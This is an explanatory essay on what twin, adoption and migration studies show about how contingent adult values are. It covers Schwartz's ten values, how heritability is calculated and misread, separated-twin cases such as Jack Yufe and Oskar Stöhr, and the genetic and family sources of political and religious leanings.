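# What adoption and migration studies reveal about how contingent adult values are

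## What it would mean for a person's values to be contingent

In psychology, a value is a general goal or standard, such as security or helping others, that a person uses to judge actions and ways of living. Adults differ a good deal in which values they put first. They also differ in their genes, the parents who raised them and the country where they grew up, and psychologists, geneticists and economists have tried to work out how strongly these factors are related to people's values. Much of their evidence comes from twins, adoptees, migrants and the children of migrants, because these groups let researchers compare people who share one factor but differ in another.

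Take a nurse of forty who grew up in Oslo and ranks security near the top of what she cares about. Would she rank it there if other parents had brought her up in Manila? If not, security is for her a contingent value: one that a person would not hold, or would hold more or less strongly, had some stated part of their life been different. The alternative has to be stated because the answer can change with it. Her concern for security might depend on the country and hardly at all on the parents, or a childhood in Manila might have altered it where one in Copenhagen would not. (The answer would also bear on value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value and act on what they infer.)

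Nobody can check what the nurse would have valued after a different childhood. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If u is the nurse, then Y_O(u) is the importance she gives to security after a childhood in Oslo, and Y_M(u) is the importance she would give it after a childhood in Manila. The effect on her of growing up in Oslo rather than Manila is Y_O(u) − Y_M(u). She had only one childhood, so we can never observe both numbers.

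Research on twins, adoptees and migrants gets round this in two ways. One is to find a close substitute for the missing case. Holland's example is a piece of laboratory equipment that a scientist trusts to respond today as it did yesterday. The nearest human equivalent is an identical twin who grew up elsewhere, though a twin is a less reliable substitute. The other way is to estimate an average effect, E(Y_O) − E(Y_M), rather than an individual one, by comparing people who had one childhood with people who had the other. This works only if the two groups were alike to begin with, and they seldom are. Migrants, adoptive parents and adoptees all tend to differ beforehand from the people around them, a problem called selection. An average can also hide individual effects. Suppose a childhood in Manila would have raised the importance of security by one point in half of Oslo's children and lowered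 it by one point in the other half. The average effect would be zero, even though the value was contingent in every child.

### Four questions about one value

Asking whether the nurse would value security as much if she had different genes is odd if taken literally. Holland counts something as a cause only if the same unit could have had it or gone without it, so schooling can be a cause of a pupil's test score, but the pupil's race or gender cannot. By that standard, a girl with the same parents and a different genome would be the nurse's sister rather than another version of the nurse. Geneticists measure a related quantity, the extent to which differences in a value between people are associated with genetic differences between them.

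Suppose a woman from Oslo values security. Whether she would value it as much with other parents is a different question from whether she would in another country, though the two are easy to confuse. Native language shows the difference. She would still have grown up speaking Norwegian if a hospital mix-up had sent her to almost any other home in Oslo, but not if she had grown up in Manila. A value could follow the same pattern, with home having hardly any effect and country a large one. Growing up in another country could mean either that her own parents emigrated before her birth or that a couple in Manila adopted her. These are two different counterfactual life histories, or lives the same person could have had but did not, and she has different parents only in the second.

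Even if the nurse's concern for security comes from her childhood, she might still come to care less about it now, at forty. Her native language depended entirely on where she grew up, and she will never have another, but experts disagree about whether values are as fixed. *Basic Human Values*, by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist whose list of values much of the research uses, reports the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards. Schwartz himself holds that people typically adapt their values to their circumstances. People whose jobs give them freedom of choice, for example, come to care more about independence and less about conformity. Security and power, by contrast, matter more to people who cannot get them, so hardship raises the importance of both. If Schwartz is right, the nurse's values also depend on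 her present life.

### Schwartz's ten values

The word "values" is too vague to specify what to measure, so most of the comparisons need a fixed list. Schwartz's list has ten values, which he derives from three requirements of human life: biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups.

| Value | What the person wants | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change |
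| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | To hold back impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
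| Tradition | To respect the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The good of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The good of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The right-hand column gives the ends of two dimensions. One runs from openness to change to conservation, which here means keeping things as they are (concern for nature belongs under universalism). The other runs from self-transcendence, or concern for others, to self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interests. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. Achievement is compatible with power but conflicts with benevolence, because someone who seeks success for themselves will often get in the way of people who need their help.

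Samples from 67 nations fit Schwartz's circle of ten values. When researchers in 18 countries added items for values they thought Schwartz might have missed, the additions matched the existing ten and no eleventh appeared. Schwartz (2022) says that people everywhere experience the conflicts along both dimensions. So the layout of the circle looks much the same across countries, but which values a person puts first, and by how much, could be contingent.

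The questionnaires, too, measure order of priority. In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath gave German families short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes taking risks and is always looking for adventures, and asked "How much like you is this person?" on a scale from 1 to 6. They then subtracted each respondent's average over all the items from each of that respondent's value scores. Two people who put the values in the same order and at the same distances therefore get the same adjusted scores, even if one marks everything high and the other marks everything low. If a person's adjusted score for security rises, the score for some other value has to fall.

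A value in this sense is broader than an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a policy, a party or a group. Values and attitudes are loosely related. Among more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, Schwartz found that people who gave high priority to tradition and conformity were less likely to agree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, while those who gave high priority to universalism and hedonism were more likely to agree. But attitudes can change without a change in values. Two people can also care equally about security and disagree about which party will provide it, so a study of party support is weak evidence about values.

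### What twins, adoptees and migrants each keep fixed

Twin studies are a common way to estimate how much of the difference in people's values is associated with genes. Identical twins (monozygotic, or MZ) share practically all their DNA. Fraternal twins (dizygotic, or DZ), like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA in which people differ. Researchers give a questionnaire to many pairs of both kinds and calculate the correlation within pairs. A correlation of 0 means that one twin's score doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means that it predicts the other's exactly. Researchers use these correlations to estimate three shares of the differences between people in one population. Heritability (A) is the share associated with genetic differences. The shared environment (C) is the share associated with non-genetic influences that make people who grew up in the same home more alike.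 The non-shared environment (E) covers everything besides genes that makes people from the same home differ, including chance and measurement error.

The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry starts from what each kind of twin pair shares. Identical twins raised together share A and C, while fraternal twins raised together share C and half of A.

rMZ = A + C  and  rDZ = A/2 + C

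Subtract the second equation from the first and C drops out, leaving half of A. Since the three shares add up to 1, the rest follows:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ),  C = 2rDZ − rMZ,  E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose the correlation for valuing tradition is .50 in identical twins and .30 in fraternal twins (both numbers are invented). Then A = 2(.50 − .30) = .40, C = .60 − .50 = .10, and E = 1 − .50 = .50. In that population, 40 per cent of the differences in how much people value tradition are associated with genetic differences, 10 per cent with the home, and 50 per cent with neither. E includes the effects of life experience, but also any inconsistency in how a person answers the same question from one day to the next.

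The results are also sensitive to small changes in the correlations. If the fraternal correlation were .35 instead of .30, heritability would fall to .30 and the share attributed to the home would double to .20. The estimates also assume that identical and fraternal twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, which critics doubt.

None of the three shares measures the effect of the country people grow up in. The families in a twin study usually live in one country, under the same laws and with much the same schools, and an influence that reaches everyone equally produces no differences to divide up. In *Why nature & nurture won't go away*, Pinker (2004) argues from twin and adoption research that growing up in the same home does little to make adults alike in personality and intelligence, but he limits this claim to homes within a given culture. If C were zero, the nurse could conclude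 that growing up in another home in Oslo would probably have made little difference, but she could conclude nothing about growing up in Manila.

In an adoption study within one country, the child has the birth parents' genes but grows up in another family's home, while the country stays the same. Balbona, Kim and Keller (2022), in *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences*, infer that adoptees' resemblance to their birth parents is genetic and their resemblance to their adoptive parents comes from the home. This holds only if the child wasn't matched to the adoptive parents in some relevant way and the birth mother passed on nothing but genes, although pregnancy is also an environment. Adoptive homes are also more alike than homes in general. Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, points out that agencies seldom choose the poorest families. A comparison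 among fairly comfortable homes can show that the differences between them had little effect, but not what effect a much worse home would have had.

Migration studies compare people who differ in their country of origin or their country of residence. One version, which economists call the epidemiological approach, compares immigrant groups living in the same country (Fernández 2010, *Does Culture Matter?*). These groups share the institutions and economy of their country of residence but differ in country of origin. If the children of Italian and Swedish immigrants to the United States still differ in some value, the source is probably something that came with their families, which may include genes. Another version compares migrants with the people who stayed behind, so the country of origin is the same and the country of residence differs. Selection bias is worst in this version, because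 people who leave may well have been more willing to take risks before they went. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2025), in *Migration and the epidemiological approach*, expect this bias to weaken among migrants' children but warn that it can return in later generations, when researchers rely on people to report a foreign ancestry and those most attached to it are the most likely to do so.

### Why heritability measures neither fixity nor origin

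A heritability of .40 means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in love of tradition among the people studied. It does not mean that genes built 40 per cent of the nurse's love of tradition, or that this part of it cannot change. The online essay *Heritability: Five Battles* uses native language to show that heritability does not measure how changeable a trait is. If everyone in the world had the same DNA, people would still speak as many different native languages as they do now, so the heritability of native language in the world population is zero. Yet no adult can exchange a native language for another, even though the variation comes entirely from upbringing.

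Genes build arms, but the number of arms a person has is hardly heritable at all. Almost everyone has two, and the exceptions are mostly the result of accidents, so giving everyone identical DNA would remove very little of the variation. Block makes the same point with fingers and adds the opposite case. Genes don't build earrings, but when only women wore them, wearing them was highly heritable, because the difference between wearers and non-wearers matched a difference in chromosomes. As men started wearing them, the heritability must have dropped, with no change in anyone's DNA.

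Genes can predict a value because they affect how other people treat those who carry them. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that despises red-haired children. Their families neglect them and their schools discriminate against them, so genes for red hair come to predict low scores on intelligence tests. In a twin study there, the effect would appear genetic, though it would vanish in a society without the prejudice. In the same way, a value can be heritable and still be contingent on country.

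A heritability of .40 describes one population at one time. If the homes in that population became more alike, the genetic share of the variation would go up. The figure also does not apply to individuals. As Block argues, a person cannot sensibly ask how heritable their own IQ is, and the same holds for the nurse's love of tradition.

### Average level and rank order

Correlations between relatives also can't detect a change that shifts everyone's score by the same amount. For example, five people in a small country might score 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 for security, then 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 twenty years later, after a war. Everyone's score has risen by one point, and so has the average level, which is how strongly the group holds the value on average. But the rank order, which is who holds the value more than whom, is the same, and the correlation between the old and new scores is 1.

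Twin correlations are also unaffected by such a shift. If every twin in the country scored one point higher after the war, each pair would be as similar as before, so the estimates of A, C and E would not change. A value can therefore be substantially heritable in both decades even though how strongly each person in the country holds it depends on the decade.

Average IQ can change quickly even if IQ is substantially heritable. Block accepts, for the sake of argument, a heritability of 60 per cent for IQ among white Americans, and notes that the average in the Netherlands rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, much too fast for genes to be the reason. Attitudes can change as much. According to Fernández, fewer than 20 per cent of Americans in 1936 approved of a married woman working if her husband could support her, and by the 1990s fewer than 20 per cent disapproved. Because polls of this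 kind survey different people each time, they show how the average changed but not whether the people who were most opposed at the start remained the most opposed.

The rank order can also change while the average stays the same. If the five people had traded scores, so that the one with 2 now had 4 and the one with 4 had 2, the rank order would be reversed, but a survey that reported only national averages would show no change. By contrast, if a different history had left everyone in Oslo a point less concerned with security, the nurse would have been less concerned with it too, but quite possibly still the most cautious person on her ward.

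## Identical twins raised in different countries

Jack Yufe and Oskar Stöhr were identical twins from Port of Spain, Trinidad, with a Romanian Jewish father and a German Catholic mother. Their parents separated in 1933, when the boys were six months old. Jack stayed with his father and grew up Jewish in Trinidad, then a British colony. Oskar's mother took him to Germany, where his grandmother raised him Catholic while his mother worked in Italy. He greeted his school principal with "Heil, Hitler" and joined the Hitler Youth. The Los Angeles Times' *Jack Yufe dies at 82* describes this as an act of survival, since his grandmother had warned him never to reveal that his father was Jewish. Jewish World Review calls him an enthusiastic member. Both could be true of a frightened boy who was only twelve when the war ended. At fifteen, Jack moved to Venezuela to live with an aunt who had survived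 Dachau. She urged him to move to Israel, and he later served in its navy.

The brothers exchanged letters and photographs for years before they met at 21, when Jack stopped in Germany on his way to the United States. Oskar took the Israeli tags off Jack's luggage and told him to say he had come from America. After six days they parted with a cold handshake and did not see each other again for 25 years. In 1979 they met again at the University of Minnesota, where the psychologist Thomas Bouchard had just begun the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart.

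Bouchard found the two men strikingly similar in temperament and rate of speech. Both were hot-tempered and competitive, read books from back to front, and flushed the toilet before using it. Jack had always thought he got his habit of fidgeting with rubber bands and paper clips from his father, until he saw Oskar do the same. But their loyalties differed. They never agreed about Israel or about who was responsible for the Second World War, and Jack was furious when Oskar referred to German soldiers as "we".

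Jack did not blame his brother. "If we had been switched, I would have taken Oskar's place for sure," he told Nancy Segal, a psychologist who worked on the Minnesota study for nine years. Segal (2017) reports in *Twins Reared Together and Apart* that each twin came to see that in the other's position he would have grown up with the views he now loathed. A person's judgement about how he would have turned out is usually weak evidence, and Jack had been wrong, or at least too confident, about where his fidgeting came from. But here he had more than imagination to go on, because a man with his genes had lived the other childhood.

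It is less clear that the brothers differed in their values. Segal describes how each hid half of his parentage. Oskar feared that someone would discover his Jewish origins and became very pro-German, while Jack feared that someone would discover his German origins and became very pro-British. Both boys could have been putting the same two values from Schwartz's list first, security and conformity. If so, their religion and their attitudes to Germany and Britain were contingent, but the values behind those attitudes may have been much the same. The case also cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the parent, because the brothers were raised in different religions as well as different countries, Jack by his father and Oskar by his grandmother.

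### Two sisters from Seoul

A more recent pair did answer questions about values. Dolan (2022), in *Psychologists found a "striking" difference in intelligence after examining twins raised apart*, describes a study by Segal and Yoon-Mi Hur of identical sisters born in Seoul in 1974. At two, one got lost on a trip to a market with her grandmother. She ended up in a hospital 100 miles away, then in foster care, and was adopted by an American family. Her sister stayed with their parents. In 2018 the American sister gave a DNA sample, which led her to her mother and to a twin she hadn't known about. The sisters met in 2021.

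The sisters took intelligence tests and answered questionnaires on personality, cultural values, self-esteem, mental health and the homes they grew up in. Both were highly conscientious and low in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, and their self-esteem was nearly identical, despite their very different homes. The Korean sister remembered a supportive, close family, and the American sister remembered a stricter, more religious one with more conflict.

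Their values differed as the reputations of the two countries would suggest. The American sister was more individualist and favoured personal autonomy and equality. The Korean sister came closer to vertical collectivism, which combines putting the group first with accepting that some of its members rank above others. The term comes from a scheme that divides both individualism and collectivism into a "horizontal" form, which favours equality, and a "vertical" form, which favours hierarchy. Triandis and Gelfand (1998), in *Converging Measurement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism*, found the same four types of answer in Korea as in the United States, so it makes sense to use the scheme in both countries, but the same score may not mean the same thing in each. A different investigator interviewed each sister in her own country, presumably in a different language, and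 a woman who thinks of herself as independent by Korean standards might not seem so to Americans.

One pair can show that a difference is possible, but not how common it is or what caused it. Identical twins raised together differ too. Segal gives a median correlation of .51 for such twins across 11 personality scales. If their scores for a value correlate at .50, the gap within pairs has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − .50)) = 1, in units of the scores' own standard deviation. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average gap is about 0.8 of a standard deviation. Two sisters brought up together in Seoul could easily have differed by that much. Dolan reports the direction of the difference in values but no scores, so we can't tell whether the gap was wider than this.

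Their IQ scores show how misleading a single pair can be. The Korean sister scored 16 points higher, while the average gap for identical twins raised together is about 7. The American sister had suffered several concussions, three of them as an adult according to Freethink, and Segal and Hur think these may explain part of the gap. She could have had the same accidents in Seoul, so the gap is not clear evidence of the effect of Korean schools. Her individualism, likewise, might owe something to her divorce or her career as a government administrator. Researchers could confidently attribute it to the United States only if they studied many pairs divided between the same two countries and found that the American twin was usually the more individualist. Membership of the Hitler Youth is easier to attribute to country, because a boy in British Trinidad had no such organisation to join.

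### Religion, tradition and authority in separated twins

The Minnesota study ran for twenty years and tested 137 separated pairs, 81 identical and 56 fraternal. Separation makes the arithmetic simpler. If nothing but genes makes separated twins alike, the shared environment drops out of both equations for twins raised together, which leaves:

r(MZ apart) = A  and  r(DZ apart) = A/2

The correlation between separated identical twins is then a direct estimate of heritability. Any extra similarity between identical twins raised together is an estimate of C, the effect of sharing a home. For the personality scales, the median correlation was .49 in separated identical twins and .51 in those raised together, so the estimate of C is .02, or practically nothing. The Minnesota group reported in *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) that separated identical twins were also about as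 similar in their social attitudes as those raised together.

Most of the study's evidence about values concerns religion. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values*, Waller and colleagues (1990) gave five questionnaires to 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs of twins raised apart. For two of the questionnaires, they also compared the answers with those of 821 pairs raised together. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation on each questionnaire.

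Bouchard, McGue and colleagues (1999), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic religiousness*, distinguished two ways of being religious. An intrinsically religious person lives by the religion, while an extrinsically religious person uses it for other ends, such as making friends.

| Scale | Correlation, 35 identical pairs | Correlation, 37 fraternal pairs | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | .37 (.04 to .63) | .20 (−.13 to .49) | .43 (.15 to .64) |
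| Extrinsic | .24 (−.10 to .53) | .38 (.06 to .63) | .39 (.09 to .61) |

The heritabilities come from a model fitted to both kinds of twin at once, which is why .43 is higher than the correlation of .37 beside it. For intrinsic religiousness, the fraternal correlation is about half the identical one, which is roughly what we would expect if genes matter. For extrinsic religiousness, however, fraternal twins were more alike than identical twins, and the formula for twins raised together would give an impossible heritability of 2(.24 − .38) = −.28. Bouchard and colleagues call their genetic finding for extrinsic religiousness "tentative at best". Even for intrinsic religiousness, the heritability could be anywhere from .15 to .64.

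People of any religion can score high for intrinsic religiousness. The team had reworded the questionnaire to suit people outside Judaism and Christianity, and a devout Jew and a devout Catholic could both agree strongly with the item "My whole approach to life is based on my religion." So how seriously people take religion can be substantially heritable even if their religion itself depends almost entirely on who brought them up.

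Right-wing authoritarianism, in psychologists' use, is a preference for keeping to social conventions and obeying authority. Twins can also share this preference but obey different governments, as an obedient boy in Germany in 1940 and an obedient boy in Trinidad would have. In *Authoritarianism revisited*, McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues (1999) measured the trait in 39 identical and 38 fraternal pairs raised apart, along with twins raised together. They attributed about 50 per cent of the variation to genes and 35 per cent to the non-shared environment, which leaves about 15 per cent for the home. The home may matter more than that, since Petrova (2026) describes a newer study in which household upbringing strongly influenced authoritarianism.

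Ludeke and colleagues (2013) tested whether authoritarianism, conservatism and religious fundamentalism are three forms of a single tendency to obey traditional authorities. According to their abstract, reproduced in MindBlog's *How much do our genes influence our political beliefs?* (2014), a single heritable factor best fitted the separated twins' answers. Its genetic and environmental sources overlapped heavily with those of Traditionalism, a personality scale covering strict moral standards, concern for propriety and respect for religious institutions. Traditionalism is close to what Schwartz means by tradition and conformity, so the result bears on values more directly than a finding about party or policy preferences would. It also means that the separate heritability estimates for religion and authoritarianism partly measure the same thing. All these studies drew on the same group of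 Minnesota twins, so any peculiarity of that group would affect them all.

### Coincidences, contact and similar homes

Much of the suspicion about separated twins comes from the stories told about them. The first pair in the Minnesota study, Jim Springer and Jim Lewis, had similar jobs in law enforcement and ex-wives with the same first name. Another pair, both volunteer firefighters from New Jersey, held their beer cans with the little finger underneath. Any two men of the same age and country will find some matches if they compare enough details, and people seldom report the differences. Accounts of the same event can also differ. Jack Yufe recalled in a 1999 documentary that he and Oskar had once turned up in the same clothes and glasses. The Los Angeles Times places this at a German railway station in 1954, and Jewish World Review at Minneapolis airport in 1979.

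Segal answers that identical twins share odd habits more often than fraternal twins do. That would be good evidence if someone had counted the habits systematically. The questionnaire results don't depend on such a count, because every twin answers the same questions. But the way twins joined the study could still bias the results. Jack proposed taking part after his wife showed him a magazine article about the two Jims and their similarities. If twins who know they are alike are more likely to volunteer, the correlations will be too high.

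Some "separated" twins had also spent years together. Mad in America (2020) objects that the Swedish study accepted pairs separated as late as age 11, and that 12 of the 30 identical pairs in the Finnish study were between 6 and 10 when they parted. This is a serious objection to those two studies. It applies much less to Minnesota, where the identical twins in the religiousness sample had spent an average of 151 days together before separation, though some pairs had spent far longer. Joseph (2020), a critic of twin research, counts six published studies of separated identical twins. The three earliest, in the United States, Britain and Denmark, included over 500 pages of case histories on 75 pairs. Critics also complain that the Minnesota team published only a few selected case histories, and this is harder to answer because outsiders can't check how separate the lives of most pairs really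 were.

Many of the twins had met before they filled in the questionnaires. Including the time before separation, the identical pairs had spent an average of 68 weeks in contact and almost 35 years apart. If contact made twins alike, those who had more of it should differ less. Bouchard and colleagues found no significant sign of this in identical twins. Among fraternal twins, more contact went with smaller differences in extrinsic religiousness (a correlation of −.33), which they attributed to chance because the identical twins showed no such pattern. They may be right, but with 35 pairs a correlation has to reach about .33 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

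Twins can also resemble each other because relatives or agencies placed them in similar homes. The Minnesota team asked participants how much their childhood homes had stressed morality and religion, and the answers of separated identical twins correlated at .32. Among participants brought up by people unrelated to them, however, this emphasis had a correlation of only .10 with their own intrinsic religiousness as adults. The similarity that placement would produce is the product of the likeness of the homes and the effect of the home on each twin:

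.32 × .10 × .10 = .003

The correlation between the twins' religiousness was .37. Even if the emphasis on religion at home had completely determined how religious each child became, the similarity between their homes would have produced a correlation of only .32. The calculation relies on adults' memories of their childhood and covers only one feature of a home, but it makes religious upbringing an unlikely explanation for the twins' similarity.

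Like adoptive homes, the homes of most separated twins covered a limited range. Bouchard said that Jack and Oskar had the greatest differences in background he had ever seen in separated identical twins, so the other pairs had grown up in more similar circumstances. The two firefighters, for example, came from different cities in the same state. Correlations from these pairs don't show how much a person's values would change with a difference in upbringing as large as the one between Jack and Oskar.

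## Twins raised together: basic values, politics and religion

Separated twins are rare, so most of the evidence on the heritability of values comes from twins raised together. In *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all published twin studies of values and grouped the results by Schwartz's two dimensions. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

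That range leaves out every estimate that was not significantly different from zero, so its low end makes values look more heritable than the full set of results would. Many of the studies are also small, and in a small study only a large estimate is likely to reach significance.

### Eight values in German children

Kandler and colleagues asked German families to rate descriptions of other people. The families included 399 complete pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 (138 identical and 261 fraternal), and 388 mothers and 249 fathers also answered. To keep the questionnaire short for the children, the researchers left out universalism and tradition, which overlap with benevolence and conformity, and measured the other eight values.

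If something about the home makes twins alike, the parents' answers can help show whether it is the parents' own values, which data from twins alone can't settle. Parents and children share half of the genes that vary between people, so heritability alone should produce a parent-child correlation of about A/2, or slightly more if the parents resemble each other. A higher correlation would suggest that parents also pass on their values by teaching or example.

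For conformity, the correlation was .39 in identical twins and .21 in fraternal twins of the same sex, after correction for age and sex. The simple formulas give:

A = 2(.39 − .21) = .36,  C = 2(.21) − .39 = .03,  E = 1 − .39 = .61

The fuller model, which also used the opposite-sex twins and the parents, put heritability at .27, the shared environment at .11 and the non-shared environment at .62. The last figure hardly moved, because it depends almost entirely on how much identical twins differ. Heritability fell mainly because the children were not very like their parents. The parents' own scores for conformity correlated at .18, so a heritability of .36 would lead us to expect a correlation between parent and child of

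½ × .36 × (1 + .18) = .21

The actual correlations between the twins and their parents were between .06 and .12. The model therefore estimated a lower heritability and attributed more of the twins' similarity to surroundings they shared with each other but not with their parents, such as friends or school. Even a heritability of .27 predicts a correlation of .16 with the parents, which is still higher than the observed values. Conformity may not be quite the same thing in a nine-year-old, who mostly has to obey adults, as in a forty-year-old parent.

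Across the eight values, heritability averaged .26 and the non-shared environment accounted for .65 of the variance. Parents' influence beyond their genes accounted for only .01, and other surroundings the twins shared accounted for .07. The remaining .01 reflected parents passing on both the genes for a value and a home that encouraged it. Some of the .65 is measurement error from a short questionnaire. After Kandler and colleagues corrected for this, average heritability rose to .37 and the non-shared environment fell to .50.

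The researchers also combined the values into Schwartz's two dimensions and got higher heritabilities, .47 for self-transcendence against self-enhancement and .41 for openness to change against conservation. Broad scores usually contain less error than narrow ones, which may explain part of the increase. Another part comes from choosing the simplest model that fitted the data, which for both dimensions left out the twins' shared environment because its effect was not significant. With it included, heritability was about .34 for each dimension and the shared environment accounted for .05 to .07 of the variance. In a sample of this size, an effect that small could easily be real without reaching significance.

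Parents may still influence their children's values, because the study could detect parental influence only where it made children resemble their own parents more than other people's parents. If a father who likes to be in charge brings up his children to obey, the study would miss his influence. It also could not detect a lesson that nearly all parents teach, because such a lesson would affect the average level of a value but not the correlations. For example, both generations put benevolence near the top of their priorities and power at the bottom. Kandler and colleagues suggest that parents may teach this order because a society needs people to care for each other more than it needs them to compete for control.

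### The same values in other samples

Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. Each child sorted 20 stickers of a cartoon character doing things such as helping others, from "very important" to "not at all important". Heritability was 29 per cent for self-transcendence, 47 per cent for self-enhancement and 31 per cent for conservation. For openness to change it was zero, and the shared environment accounted for 19 per cent of the differences. In Germany, by contrast, the dimension that contains openness to change was substantially heritable.

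Two studies measured similar values in older twins. *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* (Schermer, Feather and colleagues, 2008) measured all ten of Schwartz's values in 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33. *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality* (Schermer, Vernon and colleagues, 2011) used a different questionnaire, in which twins in Canada with an average age of about 24 ranked two lists of 18 values. It analyzed only 93 identical and 50 same-sex fraternal pairs.

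| Value | German children | Australian adults | Canadian twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | .27 | .38 | .42 |
| Achievement | .47 | .00 | .43 |
| Security | .00 | .31 | .46 |
| Self-direction | .39 | .15 | .53 |
| Benevolence (in Canada, a broader prosocial scale) | .40 | .28 | .63 |
| Hedonism (in Canada, enjoyment) | .12 | .18 | .36 |

The studies differ on which values are the most heritable. Achievement had the highest heritability of any single value in the German children and the lowest in the Australian adults. Heritability estimates for security ranged from zero in Germany to .46 in Canada, so we can learn very little from these figures about how heritable security is. Age might explain some of these differences, but it can't explain why the Australians and Canadians, who were mostly in their twenties, differed so much on achievement and self-direction.

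A more likely explanation is that the estimates are very imprecise. In the Australian study, the 95 per cent interval for heritability included zero for seven of the ten values. The exceptions were benevolence, tradition and conformity, and only conformity's interval, 20 to 50 per cent, was clearly above zero. For tradition, the interval was 1 to 62 per cent for heritability and 0 to 46 per cent for the shared environment. The Canadian intervals were all above zero, but the scales were poor. The security scale had only two items, and people who ranked one high were hardly more likely to rank the other high.

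The Canadian study suggests how genes might affect values. The twins also filled in a personality questionnaire, and of 63 significant correlations between a value and a personality trait, 35 appeared to be partly genetic. For example, twins who ranked self-direction high also tended to describe themselves as independent, and largely the same genetic differences predicted both. A child with an independent temperament may come to value independence, which would make the value heritable even if no genes were specific to it.

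*Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study by Timothy Bates of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. It measured two parts of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Impartial concern for everyone's welfare had a heritability of 58 per cent, and willingness to harm some people for the greater good had a heritability of 42 per cent. Growing up in the same home had little effect on either.

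The genetic influences on the two parts were largely separate, so someone whose genes incline them to care about strangers is not especially likely to accept harming one person to save five. The study is better evidence that concern for others is heritable than that attachment to utilitarian philosophy is. Concern for others is close to universalism on Schwartz's list.

### Labels and leanings

Twin studies of politics have been much larger. In *Not by Twins Alone*, Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues (2010) analysed a largely Virginia-based survey of almost 30,000 American twins, parents, siblings, spouses and children. Participants read 28 short phrases, such as "death penalty", "gay rights" and "property tax", and answered "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain" to each. The researchers combined these answers into an index running from liberal to conservative. The survey also recorded which party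 each person identified with.

In these results, a label is the party or church a person belongs to, and a leaning is the general direction of their views. The family row in the table below combines the parents' direct influence, surroundings that all siblings share, and surroundings that only twins share.

| Share of the differences | Party, men | Party, women | Ideology, men | Ideology, women |
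|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | .13 | .10 | .58 | .34 |
| Family environment | .38 | .44 | .02 | .14 |
| Overlap of genes and family environment | .11 | .10 | .01 | .16 |
| Non-shared environment | .38 | .36 | .01 | .01 |
| Inconsistent answers over two years | not separated | not separated | .38 | .34 |

Party affiliation depended much more on the family than on genes, while ideology depended much more on genes. This contrast was sharper in men. In women, genes and home had an overlap of .16, meaning that parents who passed on genes associated with conservatism also tended to provide a more conservative home. That part cannot be attributed to genes or home alone.

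Participants' opinions of a party were about three times as heritable as their identification with one. The heritability of their responses to the phrases "Democrats" and "Republicans" was between .31 and .42. Calling oneself a Democrat reflects family and community as well as a liking for what the party stands for, and a child can pick up the label from parents without knowing the party's policies.

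How strongly people attach themselves to a party, whichever party it is, also seems to be heritable. Hatemi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong genetic influence on it. A loyal Republican might therefore have been an equally loyal Democrat if different parents had raised him.

Religion shows much the same division. The children of Methodists usually become Methodists because their parents took them to a Methodist church. Genetic differences hardly predict people's denomination but predict their devoutness much better, as the Minnesota study of separated twins also suggested.

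Attitudes to nuclear power were heritable in this survey, even though it had been a political issue for only a generation or two, far too short a time for genes about it to evolve. Hatemi and colleagues suggest that genes affect older and more general dispositions, such as sensitivity to threat or wariness of outsiders, which then influence opinions on whatever issues a country is debating. A wary person might favour a border wall in one country and, in another where immigration is not in dispute, hold a quite different opinion for the same reason. On this account, attitudes are still contingent on the country, even though the dispositions behind them are partly heritable.

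Suppose a hospital had sent the baby of two Democrats home with a Republican couple in the same town. Based on these results, he would probably have grown up a Republican, but a more liberal one than his parents expected. This guess relies on averages and assumes that both homes lie within the range the survey covered. Authoritarianism may not fit the pattern either. It is more a leaning than a label, yet upbringing strongly influenced it in the newer study, Kandler, Instinske and Bell's *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, which drew on 1,440 twin families.

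### What changes when people leave home

The balance between genetic and home influences also depends on age. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a 1997 study in which the geneticist Lindon Eaves and colleagues compared twins aged 9 to 75. They found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before age 20. After 20, identical twins were significantly more alike than fraternal twins.

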